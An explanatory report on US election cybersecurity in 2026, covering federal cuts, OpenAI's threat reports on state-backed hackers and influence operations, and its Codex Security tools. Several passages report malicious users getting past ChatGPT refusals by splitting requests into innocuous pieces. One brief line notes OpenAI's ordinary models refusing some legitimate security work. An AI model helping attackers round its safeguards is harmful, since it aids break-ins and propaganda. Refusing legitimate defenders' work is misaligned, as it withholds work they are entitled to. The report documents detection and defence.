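# OpenAI's 2026 support for election cybersecurity defenders

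## Who protected US election systems before the 2026 midterms

In 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, offered security tools to election defenders, the people who protect the computer systems behind US elections. They are state and local officials, the companies that make voting equipment, the vendors that service it, and the security staff who work for all of them. OpenAI announced the offer on 27 May in a post about its plans for the year's elections (the "May plan") and widened access before the midterms on 3 November. Until early 2025 election defenders could get free help from the federal government, but much of that help had gone by the time OpenAI made its offer.

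### The parts of an election system

The United States has no national voting system. Each state runs its own elections, mostly through thousands of county and municipal offices. These offices buy different equipment, but the parts are much the same everywhere. In this report, an "election system" is the equipment and software used to register voters, check them in, mark and count ballots, and report results.

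| Part | What it does | Usual connection to the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Registration database | Holds the state's list of eligible voters | Online, with public pages where people register or check their details |
| Electronic poll book | A tablet or laptop on which poll workers check voters in | Often on a wireless or mobile network, so that polling places can share one list |
| Ballot-marking device | Lets a voter choose on a screen, then prints the ballot | Normally offline |
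| Tabulator | Scans and counts ballots | Normally offline, though some places send unofficial totals by modem on election night |
| Election management software | Lays out ballots, programs the machines and adds up their totals | Normally on separate office computers, off the internet |
| Results reporting | Publishes unofficial totals | Online |

Some machines do two of these jobs. Verified Voting, a nonprofit that tracks voting equipment, lists the ExpressVote XL as both a marking device and a tabulator.

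Anyone in the world can probe a registration website. Tabulators are kept offline and are much harder to reach, but before an election staff load each one with files from the election management software, usually on a memory stick. Malicious code on the office computer that runs this software could therefore reach every tabulator in a county. Paper ballots limit the damage because officials can check a machine's count against them. Nearly all jurisdictions now use them, according to *Written Statement of Lawrence D. Norden* (Norden, 2026), testimony from a vice president of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law institute.

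A vulnerability is a flaw that someone can abuse, an exploit is a working way to abuse it, and a patch is a software change that removes it. For example, a registration website has a vulnerability if it passes whatever a visitor types straight to its database. An exploit could be a line of text that makes the database return every voter's record, and the patch could be a few lines of code that check the input first. If defenders find the flaw before attackers do, they may be able to patch it before anyone exploits it. Each office still has to install the patch, and a change to a certified voting system may need approval beforehand.

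### Who builds the equipment

Three companies dominate the market for voting machines. The largest is Omaha-based Election Systems and Software (ES&S), followed by Liberty Vote and Texas-based Hart InterCivic. Liberty Vote's equipment served more than a quarter of registered voters in November 2024, according to *What's next for Liberty Vote, the company formerly known as Dominion?*, an article from Votebeat, a news site that covers election administration. The company was called Dominion Voting Systems until October 2025, when Scott Leiendecker, a former Republican election official, bought and renamed it. Leiendecker also founded KNOWiNK, the leading maker of electronic poll books. Donald Trump and his allies had falsely claimed that Dominion's machines switched votes in 2020, and Fox News paid $787 million to settle Dominion's defamation suit.

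The US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency, registers manufacturers and certifies voting systems. It has limited power to make rules and works mostly through grants, guidance and other encouragement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Election Assistance Commission (EAC)*. States can choose whether to require certification, and many require either certification or testing in a federally approved laboratory.

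A manufacturer must register with the EAC before it can submit a voting system for federal testing. Registration shows that the manufacturer has met the entry requirements of the EAC's testing programme. In its official list, *Registered Manufacturers* (2025), the EAC warns that registration does not mean it endorses a company or its products, or that it will certify those products.

At least nine companies were on the EAC's list of registered voting system manufacturers on 23 December 2025. Seven of them also had certified systems, according to the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* (2026): the big three, Clear Ballot, MicroVote, Unisyn and Smartmatic. The other two were Avante and Votrite. Votrite had been registered since 2022, according to Kiosk Marketplace's *Federal agency approves Votrite as registered voting machine manufacturer* (2022). The true number is probably ten, because EAC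 slides (2026) show that VotingWorks had a system under federal test in January 2026, and only a registered manufacturer can submit one.

The EAC registers makers of poll books separately. Its *ESTEP Registered Manufacturers* (2026) listed four companies in May 2026: KNOWiNK, Tenex, VR Systems and ContentActive. The main list therefore covers the machines that mark and count votes, and omits firms that supply only poll books or registration software, the parts of election systems most likely to be online.

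Two associations bring together the officials who depend on these companies. The National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) represents the states' chief election officials, and the National Association of State Election Directors (NASED) represents the directors who run elections day to day. Federal agencies usually go through these associations to reach every state.

### Attacks on machines and attacks on opinion

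Foreign governments have interfered in US elections in two ways that call for different defences. One is hacking election systems. In 2016, Russian actors scanned state election systems for weaknesses and tried to break in. The other is a covert influence operation, a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics by people who hide who they are. In 2024, officials had to debunk videos linked to Russia that purported to show election workers destroying ballots, CBS News reported. Software patches could not have stopped the videos, which required no access to voting machines.

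Hacking and efforts to influence voters can overlap. In the same year, hackers stole documents from Trump's campaign in what investigators called a hack-and-leak operation, in which hackers steal material and then publish it to influence voters. The distinction still matters because the political dispute over federal election security began with the government's work against false information, and the cuts that followed also affected its work on hacking.

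### What Washington built after 2017

In January 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) responded to the Russian attempts by declaring election systems critical infrastructure. This gave election offices access to security help that DHS already offered to other essential services. Many state officials disliked the decision, and in February the National Association of Secretaries of State (NASS) passed a bipartisan resolution urging the new Trump administration to rescind it. NASS feared it would lead to federal control of elections.

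The administration kept the designation, and in 2018 Congress created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within DHS. Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026) reports that the agency's first leaders won over officials by promising that all help would be voluntary and that states would stay in charge. Matt Crane, a Colorado county clerk who had worried that the agency would go too far, later worked for it as a contractor.

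CISA scanned election offices' systems for vulnerabilities, ran emergency exercises for officials, and helped after incidents. It hired an election security adviser for each of its ten regions. Intelligence agencies also gave officials and equipment makers briefings, some of them classified, according to CISA's *Election Infrastructure Subsector-Specific Plan* (2024). By Norden's count, CISA carried out more than 700 cybersecurity assessments and 1,300 physical security assessments for local election jurisdictions in 2023 and 2024. Because there are thousands of jurisdictions, most had no cybersecurity assessment from CISA in those two years.

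More offices got help through two information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which CISA funded and a nonprofit, the Center for Internet Security, ran. An ISAC gathers threat reports from its members and warns the others. The Multi-State ISAC (MS-ISAC), which later ran a pilot with OpenAI, serves state and local governments in general and had more than 18,000 members in March 2025, according to Spotlight PA (2025). The Elections Infrastructure ISAC (EI-ISAC) dates from February 2018. All 50 states had joined by the end of that year, and by mid-2024 it had more than 3,500 members. It also supplied protective software, including a service that blocks known malicious web addresses, which mattered most to small offices with few technical staff.

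### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration began to dismantle these protections within weeks of taking office. In February 2025 it put the ten regional advisers on leave, according to an NPR story carried by Michigan Public (2025). Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI task force that countered foreign influence campaigns, to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end what she called risks of "further weaponization".

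According to Votebeat's *U.S. agency has stopped supporting states on election security, official confirms* (2025), CISA emailed NASS and NASED on 3 March 2025 to say it had stopped funding the EI-ISAC and paused the rest of its election security work for an internal review. Governing reported that CISA announced heavy cuts to the MS-ISAC eight days later. Route Fifty's *What's next for cybersecurity, election info sharing?* (2025) reports that the cuts totaled about $10 million a year, which a CISA spokesperson said was less than half of the agency's funding for the two bodies. The Center for Internet Security then withdrew its support from the EI-ISAC. CISA said this was the nonprofit's own decision.

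The EI-ISAC survived as a paid service. By the summer of 2026 it had a patchwork of members across 44 states, CNN's Sneed, Lyngaas and Perez reported in *Trump admin tries to rebuild election security infrastructure it gutted*. In some states the state office pays for everyone, and in others each county decides for itself.

By July 2026 CISA had lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its workforce, according to CBS News' *Trump zeroes in on election security* (2026). It did not open an election-day situation room for the November 2025 elections, though it had run one for years. Congress tried to reverse some of the cuts in April 2026, when the report attached to the year's DHS funding law directed CISA to continue the EI-ISAC and the regional advisers. On 2 September two senior Democrats complained in a letter, published by Senator Padilla's office (2026), that none of the more than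 $39.6 million in appropriated funds had reached the EI-ISAC. The president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could mean 900 more layoffs, according to Clark and Mannix's *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (2026).

The administration mainly argued that CISA had strayed from its job. Under President Biden, the agency had helped states monitor false claims about elections on social media, which sometimes led to requests that companies take posts down. Republicans called this censorship. CISA (2025) told Congress in a letter of 4 March 2025 that it was reviewing its election work to bring it into line with its legal powers. A spokesman later told Votebeat that the agency had been "performing duties outside of its statutory authority – to include electioneering and censorship". CISA defended the cuts to the two ISACs differently,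 saying in a statement quoted by The Record that they would "eliminate redundancies" and save taxpayers' money. It added that election offices could still get security assessments, exercises and help after an attack, on the same terms as other critical infrastructure.

The first argument applies mainly to CISA's work against false information, which the agency had already stepped back from before Trump returned to office. It hardly applies to scanning a county's website for flaws or warning neighbouring counties about an intruder. The case for cutting those services is that they were redundant, but CISA said it did not plan to publish the review that might have shown this.

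Officials' experiences differed, so it is unclear how available the remaining services were. West Virginia's Republican secretary of state, Kris Warner, said that CISA had kept checking his state's public websites at no cost. According to ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan* (2026), other secretaries of state told the Associated Press that they could no longer get live exercises or penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. Sneed and colleagues found that a handful of states had obtained occasional help, sometimes by not mentioning in the request that it was for elections. It seems that CISA's general services for state and local governments survived in part and that most of the help designed for elections did not.

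Critics think the loss is serious. Norden told a forum held by House Democrats that 75 per cent of local election officials in the Brennan Center's 2026 survey said their state or local governments had provided no extra resources to address the cuts. Another 6 per cent said the state and local response had fully made up for them. He thinks foreign threat intelligence is the hardest to replace, because no state can gather it alone. Several Republican officials are less worried. Iowa's secretary of state, Paul Pate, said his office had learned from CISA how to run its own exercises and teach others, though he too complained about the rising cost of security.

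Some election officials and vendors also trust CISA less. In June 2025, hackers broke into Arizona's online portal for candidates and replaced their photographs with pictures of Ayatollah Khomeini. Secretary of State Adrian Fontes, a Democrat, delayed telling CISA because he had lost confidence in it. Three election technology companies told Votebeat that they now share less sensitive information with the agency, and some vendors fear that data about their vulnerabilities could be exposed or used against them. This loss of trust may matter more for voting machines than the budget figures do, because manufacturers need to be able to report the flaws they find.

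The government changed course in the summer of 2026. CISA reassigned some of its remaining staff as liaisons to the states, and on 10 August, 85 days before the vote, it held one of its first broad calls with state election officials, as Landers (2026) reported for PBS in *State voting officials join CISA election security call*. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had promised an election security plan by mid-August, but the 13-page plan came out on 24 September. The free services included threat information, vulnerability scanning and training, and Mullin said that CISA had "returned to its core mission", according to the US Department of Homeland Security (2026), in *DHS Releases 2026 Election Infrastructure Security Plan*. Nevada's secretary of state, Cisco Aguilar, a Democrat, criticized the timing: "For them to come in five weeks before the election, yeah, nice effort." On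 the eve of the election, the New York Times reported that CISA would be "largely absent" on the day, as quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026).

By then the states had made other arrangements. Minnesota expected to spend about $250,000 on private penetration tests. Georgia's emergency management agency does much of the state's scanning, and at least 13 states had bought MS-ISAC membership for all their public bodies by April. Former CISA specialists had moved to nonprofits and large technology companies, many of which offered election offices free services. But about two dozen states have banned private funding of elections since 2020, when a foundation backed by Mark Zuckerberg gave money to election offices. According to Sneed and colleagues, at least some of those laws also stop officials from accepting free security services from private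 organisations.

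## OpenAI's reports on state-backed hackers and influence operations, February 2024 to February 2026

State-backed hackers and propagandists use ChatGPT, so OpenAI has some foreign threat intelligence of its own. Since February 2024 it has published threat reports on users it banned for hacking, covert influence operations, scams or similar abuse. By October 2025, when OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, the reports had covered more than 40 networks of accounts. The hackers mostly wanted help with routine work such as fixing code, and most of the influence operations reached few real people. None of the hacking cases OpenAI published up to February 2026 involved an attack on an election system.

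### How a threat report comes about

Many investigations begin with a lead from outside the company. OpenAI found all three hacking groups in its *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) through tips from unnamed sources. After Clemson University researchers published a study of accounts that were posting about Rwanda's election, OpenAI found the ChatGPT users who had produced the posts. In other cases, the company's own checks for abuse flagged suspicious accounts. One lead came by luck, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025). A fraud ring, probably in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write a text message and sent it to apparently random British phone numbers, including an OpenAI investigator's.

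Investigators then look for other accounts that the same people control. They compare the accounts' internet infrastructure, the language of the prompts, the users' working hours and the tasks they give ChatGPT. In one 2025 case, a hacker opened a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening malicious files. For an influence operation, investigators search social media for posts that match ChatGPT's output. They also use ChatGPT to translate and sort the material. OpenAI said in October 2024 that its AI tools had cut some steps from days to minutes.

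These users mostly use ChatGPT after they have set up email and social media accounts but before they release malware or publish posts. OpenAI can therefore see drafts and unfinished code that email providers and social media companies cannot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes hackers with possible links to North Korea who pasted code into ChatGPT for debugging. The code contained the web addresses of malicious programs that security companies apparently did not know about. OpenAI submitted the addresses to an online scanning service, and several companies' security products now detect the programs.

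OpenAI is usually less sure who the users are. Language and working hours can point to a country, but they seldom show who is paying. In October 2025 the company listed several similarities between a group of Korean-language users and hackers whom security researchers had tied to North Korea, but said it could not make the attribution itself. When OpenAI does name a state-backed group, it generally relies on a link that governments, security companies or an unnamed source has already made.

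A ban closes an operation's ChatGPT accounts but not the websites and fake profiles its users have built elsewhere, and they can sign up again under new names. The effects of bans have varied. In June 2024 OpenAI banned an operation it called A2Z, which ran about 150 accounts on X and Facebook and mostly praised the government of Azerbaijan. The accounts OpenAI had identified were inactive through that summer's elections in the EU, Britain and France. Some started posting again in late August, and a few of their new posts appeared to come from another company's model. The ban on STORM-2035, an Iranian operation that posed as American news outlets, had less effect. Its websites each kept publishing about eight articles a week, according to Microsoft's *MTAC Election Report 5* (2024).

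OpenAI normally shares what it finds with "industry partners", such as social media platforms and security firms, and sometimes with governments. After the STORM-2035 ban, OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) said the company had informed "government, campaign, and industry stakeholders". It did not name them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included any state election office. In the hacking cases it published in 2025, OpenAI mentioned sharing with companies and the security community, but not with any government agency. An election office would probably have learned of those cases from the public report, or benefited indirectly when its security software began to recognize the malware.

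### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates most influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Ben Nimmo proposed the scale in *The Breakout Scale* (Brookings Institution, 2020) as a way to compare operations soon after researchers find them. A rating depends on how many platforms and communities the material reaches, and on whether anyone outside social media picks it up.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | A case that OpenAI put there |
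|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Iran-linked accounts that posted only on X (June 2025) |
| 2 | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | Posts from China on both sides of the US tariff debate (June 2025) |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts written for Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X (February 2026) |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | Articles critical of the US on Latin American news sites (February 2025) |
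| 5 | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | – |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | – |

Nimmo, who devised the scale, later joined OpenAI and is the first listed author of its June and October 2025 reports. The scale relies on public evidence such as shares, replies and news articles, so outsiders can check a rating and sometimes correct it. In October 2024 OpenAI put Stop News, a Russian operation with fake news sites for Africa and Britain, in category 3, mainly because the websites of several organizations, including a Welsh school and a Yorkshire church, announced "information partnerships" with it. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had used flaws in the websites to add the announcements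 without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI lowered the rating to category 2 a year later.

The scale measures spread, which is only a rough guide to whether anyone changed their mind. A low rating is good evidence that an operation did not go viral, but weaker evidence that it did no harm. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations* (2026) argues that influence can be judged rigorously only by comparing what people did with what they would probably have done anyway. OpenAI has not attempted that comparison, which would be very hard to make from chat logs and view counts. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) makes a different objection, that some operations do not need a large audience. It cites Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which called in 2025 for new ways to judge operations that build relationships and work their way into communities.

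### The 2024 election year

OpenAI published its first threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*, on 14 February 2024. OpenAI and Microsoft had identified five state-backed groups using OpenAI's services: two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The Russian group, Forest Blizzard (also known as Fancy Bear), had hacked the Democratic National Committee in 2016. It mainly used the services to research satellite communications and radar imaging. The other groups translated documents, looked for errors in code and drafted what were probably phishing messages. OpenAI concluded that its models gave hackers "only limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what public tools already offered. Earlier tests of GPT-4 with outside security experts had suggested the same.

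OpenAI's election work in 2024 was mostly about information. *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* (2024) describes its bans on applications for political campaigning and on chatbots that impersonated candidates. Under an arrangement with NASS, ChatGPT directed people who asked how or where to vote to CanIVote.org. It gave about a million such answers in the month before the US election, and in the same month it refused more than 250,000 requests for pictures of Trump, Harris, Vance, Biden and Walz. OpenAI was therefore working with the states' chief election officials on voter information two years before it offered security tools to election defenders.

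At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, OpenAI and 19 other technology companies signed a voluntary accord with a similar focus on deceptive AI content in that year's elections. They promised to help detect and label faked audio, video and images of candidates and election officials, as well as false information about how to vote, but the accord did not deal with hacking.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (May 2024) described five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none rated above category 2. By October, OpenAI had found four networks with at least some material about elections and rated all four category 2.

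STORM-2035 was the operation most clearly aimed at the US presidential race. It used ChatGPT to write long articles for five websites, some posing as progressive and others as conservative, and short comments for about a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Microsoft had exposed some of the websites first. OpenAI then connected them to the social media accounts, and Meta tied the Instagram account to an earlier Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments.

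A2Z also wrote some comments about American politics, but the case with the widest reach in the October 2024 report was a hoax. In June an X account whose owner was probably in the United States posted what looked like an error message from a Russian bot that had run out of ChatGPT credits while arguing for Trump. ChatGPT could not have produced the message. Posts about it drew thousands of shares, and OpenAI put the hoax at the top of category 3. After the vote, OpenAI said it had seen no influence operation about the US election use its models to go viral or build a lasting audience.

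### The hackers of 2025

A Russian-speaking malware developer whom OpenAI called ScopeCreep took unusual care to stay hidden. The developer signed up with temporary email addresses, used each ChatGPT account for a single conversation about one small improvement, and then abandoned it. The malware was hidden in a fake copy of Crosshair-X, a popular add-on for video games. It could steal passwords and login cookies from a victim's browser and alert the developer through the messaging app Telegram. The developer used ChatGPT mainly for debugging, but also asked how to make Windows' built-in antivirus ignore the malware. OpenAI's systems detected the accounts, and the code-hosting company that hosted the fake add-on removed it. OpenAI found no sign that the malware had spread widely and described its features as "not particularly novel".

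The same report covers users whose infrastructure overlapped with that of two Chinese hacking groups, Vixen Panda and Keyhole Panda. They asked for help with scripts that guess passwords and scan servers for ways in. They also looked up public information about US Special Operations Command, satellite equipment and government identity cards. One user explored having a language model read the results of a scan, write the next command, and repeat the process with each new result. Another worked on software to control a fleet of Android phones that would post and like content on social media, which shows that the same group can do both hacking and influence work. OpenAI mentioned no refusals in this case or ScopeCreep's. It found no evidence that the Chinese users had gained abilities they could not have got from public sources.

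The October 2025 report adds three cases. In the first, a Russian-speaking developer with apparent ties to criminal groups wanted software to take over computers remotely and steal passwords. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests. The developer then asked for separate pieces of code, each with possible innocent uses, and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI calls such requests a "gray zone" and says it looks for patterns across a user's behaviour, because no single request would reveal the user's intent.

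The Korean-language users divided their work by account, so one account might deal only with browser extensions and another only with private network connections. They drafted phishing emails about cryptocurrency and tested ways to extract saved passwords. Their activity resembled that of hackers who had targeted South Korean diplomatic missions, though OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware used in those attacks.

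The last group worked in Chinese and overlapped with hackers who had targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American universities and think tanks. It wanted fixes for its malware and polite, formal emails in Chinese, English and Japanese that seemed to come from academics or conference organizers. In OpenAI's view, the group gained "incremental efficiency" by making fewer language errors and fixing failures faster.

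As far as OpenAI reported, none of these people asked about registration databases, poll books or voting machines. The nearest case was probably in 2024, when OpenAI banned accounts that seemed to belong to CyberAv3ngers, a group with reported ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards that had broken into equipment at a Pennsylvania water authority the year before. The group had asked ChatGPT for the default passwords of industrial devices. In early 2026 OpenAI described users, probably in China, who drafted emails inviting state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations, but they were interested in people who worked in business and finance.

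This is only modest reassurance, because OpenAI publishes a selection of its cases and may have missed others altogether. Methods such as password guessing and phishing also work against a county election office much as they do against a military supplier.

### Influence operations in 2025 and 2026

STORM-2035 came back in 2025 with a smaller operation. Its operators wrote their prompts in Persian and asked for about a dozen posts at a time in English or Spanish. The posts appeared on X from accounts posing as residents of the US, Britain, Ireland and Venezuela. They criticized Trump's immigration policies, supported Scottish independence and claimed that Iran's military strength had forced the US to negotiate. A typical post had 150 to 350 views and no likes. One account that usually posted in English about Scotland posted in Spanish, perhaps because someone had mixed up the accounts. OpenAI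 put the operation in category 1.

OpenAI used a lead from Meta to find Uncle Spam, a Chinese operation that argued both for and against tariffs, sometimes in the same working session. The operation used ChatGPT to create logos for invented American veterans who opposed the administration. It also asked for code to collect profiles and follower lists from X and Bluesky, and for help working out what kind of people owned the profiles. OpenAI did not mention ChatGPT refusing any of these requests. Most of the posts received few or no likes, and OpenAI rated the operation category 2.

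OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) reports that in October 2025 a user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included sending Japanese politicians fake complaints from supposed foreign residents, accusing Takaichi of far-right sympathies, and stirring up anger over living costs and US tariffs. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

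The user had also asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a much larger programme of "cyber special operations". According to the reports, one province had 300 people working on the programme, which used more than 100 tactics. Operators had supposedly posed as US immigration officials to frighten a dissident, and forged documents from a US county court to get a social media account removed. OpenAI could not confirm most of this, but it found traces online of several of the campaigns the user described. ChatGPT had refused to help plan one campaign, but the reports it edited gave investigators a view of the whole programme.

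The campaign against Takaichi had little visible effect. None of the YouTube videos OpenAI found had more than four views. By the user's own figures, fewer than 150 of the more than 50,000 posts by one unit on Western platforms received over 300 shares or comments. The harassment of dissidents may have done more damage. The user claimed that some dissidents had posted less or given up entirely, and OpenAI thought these claims "should not be taken lightly". OpenAI gave this case no Breakout rating, although it rated the other three influence operations in the report. The Breakout scale measures public reach, so it captures little of the effect of threats to one person.

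Another case from that report suggests why so many of these operations fail to find an audience. A user with links to Rybar asked ChatGPT for seven posts in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. A post from an account with over 600,000 followers got more than 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Six posts are a small sample, but they support OpenAI's view that an account's existing audience matters more than whether AI wrote the text.

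The same user edited a proposal for an election interference team in Africa that would use local agents and large public events as well as online work. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had carried it out. Other operations had tried to influence voters in Ghana in 2024 and Germany in 2025. All of these cases targeted opinion, and OpenAI did not mention the equipment that records and counts votes in any of them.

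### Did the models give attackers anything new?

From February 2024 to October 2025, OpenAI repeatedly concluded that its models helped hackers do familiar things faster but gave them no offensive abilities they could not have found elsewhere. The evidence was fairly direct, since OpenAI could read both the requests and the answers. Most of the requests concerned well-known techniques, and some of the hackers remained careless. The Chinese-language phishing group discussed details of encryption but then protected its malware's traffic with a simple fixed key. It also left implausible contact details in its emails.

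Security firms had independently described several of the groups, which makes OpenAI's account of who they were more credible. But only OpenAI has the groups' conversations with its models, so outsiders cannot easily check how much the models contributed, and the company has a commercial interest in what people conclude about that.

OpenAI also sees only part of what its users do. It often cannot tell where code goes after users copy it, or which other models they use. Anthropic exposed an influence operation in 2025, and OpenAI learned from Anthropic's report that the people behind it were connected to A2Z. The phishing group looked into automating its work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The reports on "cyber special operations" mentioned models that ran on local machines, where no AI company can see the conversations. OpenAI may never have noticed more careful hackers, in which case the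 published examples would make hackers in general look less capable than they are.

"Nothing new" is also a narrow test. Better English makes a phishing email harder to spot, even if the trick behind it is decades old. OpenAI said in 2024 that, before AI, an operation on the scale of A2Z would probably have needed a large team. A small group that can do a large team's work has gained a new practical capability, although each comment it posts may be ordinary.

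It is unclear whether the conclusion still held in 2026. The February report covers scams, influence operations and approaches to American officials, but it has no malware or break-in case that could test the conclusion. The earlier findings also concerned earlier models. In October 2024 OpenAI linked its conclusion to an assessment of GPT-4o, a model it did not think had materially improved anyone's ability to exploit vulnerabilities in real systems. A year later it said it was strengthening its safeguards as its models became more capable. By then it was also developing tools to find vulnerabilities for defenders, and a model that does this well could also help attackers.

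## The security tools OpenAI built between October 2025 and May 2026

In the seven months before the May plan, OpenAI released the two tools that it then offered to voting-machine makers. Codex Security is a software agent that searches a codebase for vulnerabilities, tests them and proposes patches. Trusted Access for Cyber (TAC) is a programme that gives verified defenders models that refuse fewer security requests, because OpenAI's ordinary models refuse some legitimate security work. OpenAI built both for software companies and security teams in general, and did not mention elections when it launched them.

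### How Codex Security works

Codex Security uses a language model to read code, work out how someone might attack it, and write and run tests. OpenAI compared this to how a human security researcher works in *Introducing Aardvark*, its October 2025 announcement of the tool under its original name. Many other security scanners compare code with a list of known mistakes, while fuzzers feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks.

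The customer first connects a repository, which holds a program's code and a record of every change to it. Codex Security then writes a threat model, a description of what the program does, what it trusts and where an attacker might get in. A good threat model for a tabulator would probably include the memory stick from which the machine loads files, because a flaw in the code that reads those files could be serious. Engineers can read and edit the threat model, and they may well need to, because the code alone doesn't show how a county stores its machines or who handles the memory sticks.

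Codex Security then searches for flaws. It first scans the repository's history, and afterwards it checks each new commit (a saved change) against the threat model and the rest of the code. It looks for realistic attack paths, the steps an outsider could take to reach a flaw. The same coding mistake may be harmless in a function that handles only the program's own data but dangerous in one that handles what a visitor types into a web page.

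When Codex Security suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a successful attack does no damage. If the attack works, engineers can examine the evidence and repeat the steps. In *Codex Security now in research preview* (March 2026), OpenAI said that the agent does this "where possible" and gets better results when the customer sets up a sandbox that matches the real product. Voting-machine makers might find it difficult to set up such a sandbox, since their software may depend on ballot scanners, printers and other special hardware.

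Finally, Codex Security writes a patch. The agent never changes the customer's code by itself, according to OpenAI's help page *Codex Security* as of October 2026. An engineer reviews the patch and can turn it into a pull request, a proposal to change the code. OpenAI also recommends using its separate code-review tool, in case the fix breaks something else.

Whether a company can use the tool also depends on where it keeps its code. The *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form* excluded teams that did not use GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting website. In late May 2026, OpenAI's documentation still described Codex Security as a product for connected GitHub repositories, and OpenAI decided who got access. A manufacturer that kept its voting software on its own servers would have had to upload a copy to GitHub to use this version. By then OpenAI also had a plugin that ran the same steps inside Codex,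 its general coding agent, which programmers can use from their own computers. In July it published the code of a command-line version but kept access to the scanner restricted, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner*.

### From private beta to 3,000 fixes

OpenAI used Aardvark on its own code for several months before opening the private beta in October 2025. The agent initially ran on GPT-5. Its early finds included a critical flaw in how an OpenAI system kept customers apart, which the company's security team patched within hours. On 6 March 2026 OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and released it as a research preview to subscribers on its Pro, Business, Enterprise and Edu plans, who could use it free for the first month.

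In the 30 days before that release, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits in beta customers' repositories. It reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity vulnerabilities, or about one serious finding for every hundred commits. On 14 April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that Codex Security had "contributed to" fixing more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities since its recent launch.

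The second figure is more useful than the first because someone thought each of those flaws was worth fixing. But OpenAI made the count itself and did not explain its method. "Contributed to" could mean anything from discovering a flaw to drafting a patch for one that engineers already knew about. Dividing 3,000 by 11,000 would not give a success rate, since the two figures cover different periods and perhaps different customers.

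Outsiders can check a smaller set of results. OpenAI used the agent on open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and reported flaws to projects including OpenSSH, GnuTLS, PHP and Chromium. By March, 14 of the flaws had CVE numbers, which identify vulnerabilities in a public catalogue, though someone else had also reported two of them. By August 2026, the public vulnerability database GCVE listed dozens of advisories that credited OpenAI's staff or a partner firm, and four that credited a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. These credits show that OpenAI's people and models were finding real flaws in widely used software, but not which of the flaws Codex Security found.

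### False alarms and missed flaws

Engineers have to investigate every report, so a tool that raises too many false alarms can take up more of a small company's time than it saves. OpenAI said in March that false positives had fallen by more than half during the beta and cases of exaggerated severity by more than 90 per cent. In one repository, "noise" had dropped by 84 per cent. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures show that the tool improved but not how good it had become. For example, if the false-alarm rate had started at 80 per cent, halving it would still leave 40 per cent.

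OpenAI also reported that Aardvark found 92 per cent of the vulnerabilities in a set of test repositories, some of which contained flaws that OpenAI had planted. A tool can score well on such a test and still raise many false alarms.

The closest outside evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's models and of Codex, its general coding agent, which lacks some of Codex Security's features. Semgrep, a company that sells a rival scanner, tested an early version of Codex on 11 Python web applications in *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025). It published a second test, with newer models, in *3.5x more true positives* (2026). Between the two tests, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, ran Codex on 100 projects that each contained a known memory error, a mistake that lets a program read or write data in the wrong place (Hou, Wang and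 colleagues, *REVELIO*, 2026).

| Test | Model and setting | Share of reports that were real | Share of known flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, September 2025 | o4-mini in Codex, Python web applications | 18% | – |
| Hou and colleagues, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex, C and C++ projects | 40% | 39% |
| Semgrep, June 2026 | GPT-5.5 with a detailed prompt, open-source projects | 69% | 9% |

The tests used different code and different rules, so the rise from 18 to 69 per cent is only a rough sign of progress. Hou and colleagues counted a report as false if the flaw did not exist or if they could not reproduce the agent's demonstration of it. That rule was strict, but they made the search easier by telling the agent which file to look in.

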